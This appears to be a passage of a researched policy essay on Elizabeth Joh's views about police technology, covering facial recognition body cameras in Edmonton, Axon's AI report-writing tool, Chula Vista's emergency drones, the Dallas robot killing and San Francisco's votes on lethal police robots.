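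Of the three, Joh has clearly endorsed only disclosure, by signing the National Academies' recommendations. Her own calls for transparency are consistent with that. She doesn't appear to have publicly backed a ban on police use or a warrant requirement. That leaves a gap in her position, because a community can learn through disclosure what its police are doing without settling what they should be allowed to do.

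Another option is to write different rules for different uses. *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025) takes this approach by separating investigation of a known crime from surveillance. This seems sensible, because a search for one robber affects far fewer people than a camera that checks every face on a street.

### Faces on body cameras

As early as the debate over police body cameras, Joh told the news site Mic, "I don't see any barrier" to adding facial recognition or licence plate readers to the cameras, according to Stanford CIS's *If We Want to Throw Body Cameras on Every Police Officer*.

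For several years, the main barrier to face matching on police body cameras was a company's promise. In 2019 Axon, which dominated the American market, agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras after its own ethics board advised against it, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. The board said in its report that the technology wasn't ready. In *Written Statement of Katie Kinsey* (2024), Kinsey, a lawyer at New York University's Policing Project, credited Axon's decision with keeping face matching off most police body cameras.

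Lawmakers did less. When Axon made its pledge, California was considering a bill to ban facial recognition on police body cameras, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. The state passed the ban later that year, but only for three years, and let it lapse at the start of 2023.

Axon's promise ended in practice in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the company's body cameras with facial recognition. Up to 50 officers took part in the trial, which was due to run until the end of the month, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The software looked for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, as the Daily Herald reported in *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Axon wouldn't say whose face-matching model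 it was using, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The province of Alberta had made body cameras compulsory for police in 2023, partly to make officers more accountable.

This is close to what Joh predicted. Edmonton is in Canada, so its example isn't evidence of what American law allows, and some US states restrict the technology. But her broader point holds up well, because a company's decision kept face matching off most cameras, and the company later changed that decision.

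Edmonton's use also differs from the search for a robber because a body camera can check everyone an officer meets, most of whom aren't suspected of anything. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes Kate Robertson, a researcher there, who thinks the technology is probably the riskiest police algorithm she has seen in Canada. Supporters can point to London, where police credit live facial recognition with contributing to 1,300 arrests in two years. That figure would be more useful alongside the numbers of faces scanned and people wrongly stopped.

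### When the record is wrong

Software that doesn't use AI can also lead police to arrest the wrong person. In August 2016 Alameda County, California, replaced a court records system from the 1970s with a program called Odyssey. Within months the public defender had learned of dozens of people who had been wrongly arrested, held in jail too long or told to register as sex offenders. Four officers arrested a 24-year-old man in Fremont on a warrant that a court had already dismissed, because Odyssey still listed it as active.

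Joh described the Fremont man's arrest in *Wrongful Arrest by Software*, her Slate piece from that December. Many of the errors seemed to come from court staff struggling with a complicated new interface, which makes it hard to classify them as software or human errors.

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in Arizona v. Evans (1995). Police had arrested a man on a cancelled warrant that was still in the computer, and the Court let prosecutors use the marijuana police found, because the mistake seemed to be a court clerk's. The ruling gives police and courts little reason to keep their data accurate. Earlier in 2016, in *Data Mistakes and Data Justice*, Joh had favourably reviewed a proposal for better criminal justice data. The possible remedies included compulsory audits and a legal claim for people harmed by errors. Audits would probably help more, since they could catch a bad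 warrant before anyone acted on it.

In 2024 Axon released Draft One, the report-writing software Joh had expected from the company. It uses body camera audio to draft a police report, which the officer then edits and signs. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One didn't keep the original draft, so no one could later compare the AI's words with the officer's changes. If the report turned out to be false, the officer could blame the software, and no one could check whether the software was at fault.

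Axon said it designed Draft One not to store its drafts, and a product manager said that storing them would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The company also stresses that officers must review each report and take responsibility for it. Its position has some merit, since courts don't usually expect officers to keep every rough draft they type. But those drafts have the same author as the final report, unlike Draft One's. Lawyers can compare the report with the body camera recording, but the recording can't show which mistakes the officer overlooked when reading the draft.

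EFF's finding is probably the clearest example of Joh's worry that a vendor's design can become public policy. But lawmakers can overrule the vendor, as California did in October 2025 with a law that makes police disclose when AI helped write a report and keep the first draft. Other places are still deciding. Canada's federal police are testing AI-written reports in Alberta and British Columbia, according to CityNews Calgary's *How Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026).

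Joh also worries that automation may cause officers to lose skills they no longer practise. She makes the general argument in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*. Writing a report forces an officer to remember what happened and explain why a stop or search was justified. An officer who only corrects a draft may get worse at both, though it would take years of data to find out.

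### Pilots as experiments

Police often introduce tools like these through a pilot, a small trial before a full purchase. Joh (2022) explained in *Reckless Automation in Policing* that her idea of treating new police software as an experiment draws on bioethics, the field that sets rules for medical research. Researchers who test a drug on people usually need approval from an independent board and consent from each participant, and they must show that the likely benefits justify the risks. Police often test new software on a neighbourhood without meeting any of these requirements.

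The comparison works well for Edmonton. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) said the trial would assess the "feasibility and functionality" of the cameras. Such a trial can show whether the software recognises faces in December weather in Edmonton, but not whether the cameras make anyone safer or what happens to people they misidentify. Medical researchers would call it a test of the equipment and would still have to test whether the treatment works.

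The comparison is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse a drug, but someone walking past an officer can't easily refuse to be filmed. The nearest substitute is a vote by elected representatives, but it would bind people who disagree, which is normal for a law but less comfortable for an experiment.

The House of Lords committee that heard from Joh was studying new technology in the justice system. Its 2022 report, *Technology Rules?*, found that Britain had no minimum scientific or ethical standards for AI tools in criminal justice. It recommended a national body to set such standards and a compulsory public register of the algorithms police use. These recommendations are the committee's, so they aren't good evidence of what Joh wants, but they would address many of her complaints.

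A full medical-style review for every software update would be excessive and delay some useful tools. Many checks take much less work. Alameda County could have run its old and new systems side by side for a few weeks and compared their lists of active warrants, which might have spared the man in Fremont a visit from four police officers.

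## Police drones and robots

Arguments about police robots tend to conflate using them to watch people, using them to apply force, and letting them decide what to do. Most of the robots that have caused controversy so far are controlled remotely by a human operator. An autonomous robot chooses some of its own actions. Joh has written about both kinds, and she is much less willing to accept autonomy in a machine that can hurt people.

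### Watching from the air

In 2014 California's legislature was considering AB 1327, a bill that would have required police to get a warrant for most drone flights. Joh and Margot Kaminski, then a law professor at Ohio State University, argued for the warrant rule in *AB 1327 (Gorell)* (2014), a memo to Governor Jerry Brown. UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Testifies on Drones for California Assembly Committee* reports that Joh also testified about drones and civil liberties to the State Assembly's Public Safety Committee on 6 August, but it doesn't give the year or connect the hearing with AB 1327. The memo is therefore the better guide to her argument.

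The two professors wanted a statute mainly because courts are slow. For years police attached GPS trackers to cars and searched the phones of people they arrested without a warrant. The Supreme Court didn't rule against warrantless tracking until 2012 or the phone searches until 2014. In the meantime, police investigated "untold numbers" of people without a judge's approval. A statute would also help the police, since officers would have a clear rule and prosecutors wouldn't risk losing drone evidence because of a later court ruling.

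Joh and Kaminski expected that courts would eventually restrict drones. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Supreme Court had held that police conducted a search when they pointed a heat sensor at a home from the street, and drones can carry heat sensors, zoom lenses and microphones. The cost of aircraft and pilots had also always limited how much police could watch from the air, and cheap drones mostly remove that limit. The memo adds that people may be less willing to join a protest if police can film it whenever they like.

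The memo is less convincing about what the federal Constitution already required. It notes that the U.S. Supreme Court warned about more revealing technology when it allowed aerial photographs of an industrial plant in 1986. But it doesn't mention California v. Ciraolo, from the same year, in which the Court let police look into a fenced backyard from a plane without a warrant. California's constitution better supported the memo's argument, because the state's supreme court had held in People v. Cook (1985) that aerial surveillance of a backyard required a warrant.

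AB 1327 would have allowed police to fly drones without a warrant in some cases, for example when someone's life was in imminent danger, after a traffic accident, or to look for fires in state parks. It would usually have required public agencies to destroy their footage within a year. Both houses passed the bill by large margins, but Brown vetoed it that September. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1327* (2014), he objected that the exceptions were "too narrow" and that the bill might require more than the federal or state constitution did.

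Brown's constitutional objection is weak, because legislatures may protect people more than a constitution requires. His record also counts against him. As the ACLU of Southern California pointed out, in 2011 he vetoed a bill that would have required warrants for phone searches, and the Supreme Court required them three years later. His complaint about the exceptions is stronger, because a burglar in an empty shop isn't an imminent threat to anyone's life and would probably be gone by the time police had a warrant for the drone.

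Some opponents of police drones also welcomed the veto. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition was campaigning to keep the Los Angeles police from having any drones, and a warrant rule would have meant accepting them in principle.

### Drones that answer emergency calls

When AB 1327 was before the legislature, no local police department in California seemed to be using drones. In 2018 police in Chula Vista, near San Diego, began sending them to emergency calls, often ahead of officers, a practice police call "drone as first responder". The drones went to about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, or 5 percent of the department's calls, according to Government Technology. By May 2026 the total had passed 25,000, DroneXL (2026) reported.

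The City of Chula Vista reports that, up to 8 May 2026, the programme's drones were first on the scene 17,170 times, arriving in an average of 97 seconds on those calls. It says they also contributed to 4,138 arrests and made it unnecessary to send patrol officers on 4,629 calls.

The last figure is probably the best argument for the drones, because it means thousands of calls in which nobody had to deal with an armed officer. The other figures need more care, because the 97-second average leaves out every call where the patrol car arrived first. The 4,138 arrests may also include some that officers would have made without a drone, so the figure doesn't show how many depended on one.

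Government Technology's analysis of Chula Vista, cited by EFF, found that police often sent drones to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health and loud music. Under AB 1327, police could have used drones for shootings and crashes but not for most of these calls, because a loud music complaint involves no threat to life and a judge can't issue a warrant in 97 seconds.

Other cities are quickly copying Chula Vista. The Federal Aviation Administration, which controls American airspace, simplified its approvals for these programmes in April 2025. By the following February it had granted waivers to more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies, compared with 976 waivers in the previous seven years. Not all of these agencies have launched a programme. Tucson, Arizona, has launched one and expects its drones to reach a scene in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's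 *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

This seems to support Joh and Kaminski's prediction about cost. Software can now fly the drones from launchpads on city roofs, so one operator can manage several at once. Flock has also found a way to use its drones as airborne licence plate readers. A drone flying to a noise complaint passes over the homes along its route, and its camera can see into backyards that an officer on the street can't. Ortiz (2026), in *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*, described an intense public backlash over warrantless surveillance and the influence of the companies involved.

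California's 2021 law on military equipment, AB 481, now covers police drones. Police must give notice and write a policy before they acquire drones, and report each year on how they used them. This is close to the order Joh has asked for since the rush to buy body cameras. But AB 481 is much weaker than AB 1327, because a city council can approve a policy that lets drones fly to any call without a warrant. Chula Vista is more open than many cities and posts a map and a brief explanation of each flight, but the map doesn't show what the camera filmed on the way.

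Joh seems to have made few public remarks about camera drones since 2014. None of her main signed pieces is about them, so describing her view of Chula Vista's use of them requires some guesswork.

### Dallas and force from a distance

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers and wounded several other people at a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him and negotiated for hours, but the talks ended in gunfire. They attached a pound of C4 to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. The police chief, David Brown, said they "saw no other option", according to The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016).

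Joh told The Guardian that, as far as she knew, American police had never intentionally used an armed robot to kill before the Dallas case. The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots* quotes this remark. Dallas was still the only known case in February 2023, when Carpenter (2023) looked back at it in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing*.

Joh's New York Times piece appeared six days after Johnson's death. She starts with the main attraction of armed robots, that they can keep officers out of danger. But she worries that force may also be easier to use from a distance, at a time when Americans were already protesting police killings. She states this conditionally, and the opposite could also be true, since an operator who isn't in danger can wait, try a warning, or let the suspect get tired. Joh accepts this in *Policing Police Robots*, a law review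 article from later that year, which says that robots might let police make arrests with less risk to the people they arrest. Which effect is bigger probably depends on the operators' rules and training.

Distance also complicates the legal test of objectively reasonable force, Joh told HuffPost just after Dallas. In her law review article, she asks whether a police robot may shoot back at a suspect who shoots at it. If the robot is only property, she reasons, police shouldn't be able to use it to hurt someone just to save it, because the law values life over property. She leaves open whether courts will treat robots as only property. Treating a remote-controlled robot that way seems right, and it would mean that an attack on the robot alone could almost never justify killing the attacker.

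Bystanders may still be in danger when the robot's operator is safe. Johnson had already shot more than ten people and was threatening to continue. It is harder to judge whether he could have hurt anyone else if police had kept him surrounded and waited. If the only people at risk were the officers who would have had to go in after him, the robot had already removed much of the danger that justified killing him.

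Experts in policing and robotics, however, found the robot's use in Dallas neither novel nor sinister, according to Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* In the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor there, said the phrase "killer robots" could be a little misleading for San Francisco's police robots because officers operate them and choose the target. This is a good answer to people who imagine a robot acting on its own, but it doesn't address Joh's point about distance, which is about how the person controlling the robot will behave.

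The columnist Rich Lowry argued for armed robots in Jewish World Review. If the public trusts an officer with a pistol, he wrote, it has no good reason to deny that officer a robot during a mass shooting or a hostage crisis. He asked whether it would have been less dystopian for more Dallas officers to get shot. Joh mostly agrees with him about standoffs like the one in Dallas, where she wrote that an armed robot might make sense, but they disagree about what comes next. Lowry's examples are all extreme emergencies, so they do little to support putting an armed robot in every squad car.

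Joh also worries about hacking. She wrote that a gun can misfire but nobody can hack it, whereas people have hacked cars and toy drones. Her argument from analogy is fairly strong, but it applies much more to robots that are permanently armed. Dallas police armed their robot for a single operation, which gave an attacker very little time, while a fleet of armed patrol robots would give attackers years to find a way to hack them.

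The Dallas case also shows a limit to Joh's slogan that "procurement is policy". The police made a weapon from a robot they already had, so a rule that only required a vote before purchase wouldn't have stopped them. According to Stanford CIS, Joh told HuffPost that it was a "jury-rigged robot" and took it as a sign of how easily police could use more advanced weapons without oversight.

### San Francisco votes twice

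In late 2022 San Francisco nearly adopted an official policy allowing what Dallas had improvised. AB 481 required the city's police to list their military equipment and define its uses. The list included 12 robots used to defuse bombs and help with hostage negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least the death robots don’t have guns*. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, told Mission Local (2022) that the police department's first draft of the policy did not address whether robots could use lethal force. Another draft banned any use of force by robots. The final draft allowed police to kill with a robot if lives were at imminent risk and the risk outweighed the other options for force.

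Peskin accepted this because the police had argued that lethal force might sometimes be the only option. That is a reason to let police use lethal force, which they could already do, but it doesn't show that they need a robot to do so.

The supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. After a week of protests and national news coverage, they reversed themselves and banned the lethal use of robots. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2022) called the second vote unanimous, while the San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted in Slashdot's *San Francisco Halts 'Killer Robots' Police Policy Following Backlash*, reported it as 8–3. The Chronicle is probably right, because ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* also gives 8–3 and says that five supervisors switched sides, which would bring the original three opponents to eight.

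The ban was provisional. The supervisors sent the question back to a committee and kept the option of allowing lethal robots in limited cases later, so the 2022 vote may not reflect the city's current rules.

Joh wrote about lethal police robots for Slate at about this time. In one way San Francisco's debate went as she would have wanted, because the police had to say in writing what they meant to do with their robots and the public could object before anyone died, whereas people in Dallas found out afterwards. But the second vote on a San Francisco law is usually a formality, and the first vote would very likely have stood if the story hadn't become national news.

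Soon after the reversal, Jay Stanley of the ACLU argued for a simpler law that would forbid police to use robots for violence at all. This would be easy to enforce and would avoid arguments about what counts as an emergency. It would also rule out the Dallas operation, which Joh was tentatively willing to defend.

### Letting the machine decide

*Policing Police Robots* is mostly about machines that don't exist yet. In one example, an autonomous police vehicle patrols a neighbourhood and detains someone who seems suspicious so that an officer miles away can question them. While the person waits, the vehicle sends out a tiny drone to collect a DNA sample.

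To stop someone briefly, police normally need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a crime. In Joh's example, the machine picks the person to stop and an officer then asks the questions. Joh doubts that having an officer approve each stop would help much if the officer can't tell why the software chose that person. She notes that Google's engineers had admitted they didn't fully understand how one of their own search systems worked.

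Human supervision becomes harder as the number of robots grows. Armies want autonomous robots partly because one person can supervise many of them, but Joh points out that someone supervising dozens of robots making split-second decisions might at most have time to veto them. Drone operators who now manage several aircraft at once face a much milder version of this problem, because the software that EFF describes flies the drone but doesn't choose whom to detain.

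Joh also expects patrol robots to repeat old patterns in policing. If software sends them where police have made the most arrests, they will go to neighbourhoods that already have the most police. An officer can ignore someone drinking on a doorstep, while a robot might report every case. A neighbourhood full of such machines, she writes, could feel like "an occupation or virtual imprisonment". Strict enforcement might treat people consistently, but only among those who live where the robots patrol.

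Joh proposes banning only robots that could decide by themselves to use force, including with a stun gun, and only until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She doubts that a permanent ban on lethally armed police robots would survive in the United States. Lethal and non-lethal weapons are hard to separate, since at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers. She also expects American police to insist on having armed robots once criminals have them.

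For most other uses she wants regulation. Police could fly camera drones with a warrant, or without one in an emergency, and could perhaps send an armed remote-controlled robot into a standoff under rules written beforehand. She leaves several harder questions open, including whether robots on ordinary patrol should carry any weapons, and whether the operator, the manufacturer or the software engineer should be responsible for a mistake. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) sorts the machines by the jobs they do, such as first response or the use of force. This is probably a better basis for rules than the word "robot", which covers both camera drones and wheeled machines carrying explosives.

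Joh thinks that machines able to use force are "poor candidates for highly variable local control", and San Francisco, which reversed its position within a week, is a decent example of why. She wants uniform national policies, with a federal commission to advise lawmakers. The federal government can't order local police to adopt its rules, so she would attach conditions to federal money. For instance, a grant for robots could bar a department from enabling them to use deadly force until it has specific guidelines in place.

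Police can get robots without a grant, which weakens this plan. Los Angeles accepted a donated robot dog in 2023, and Dallas police already owned the robot they used to kill Johnson. Within California, AB 481 applies more broadly because it covers how police use their robots as well as how they get them.
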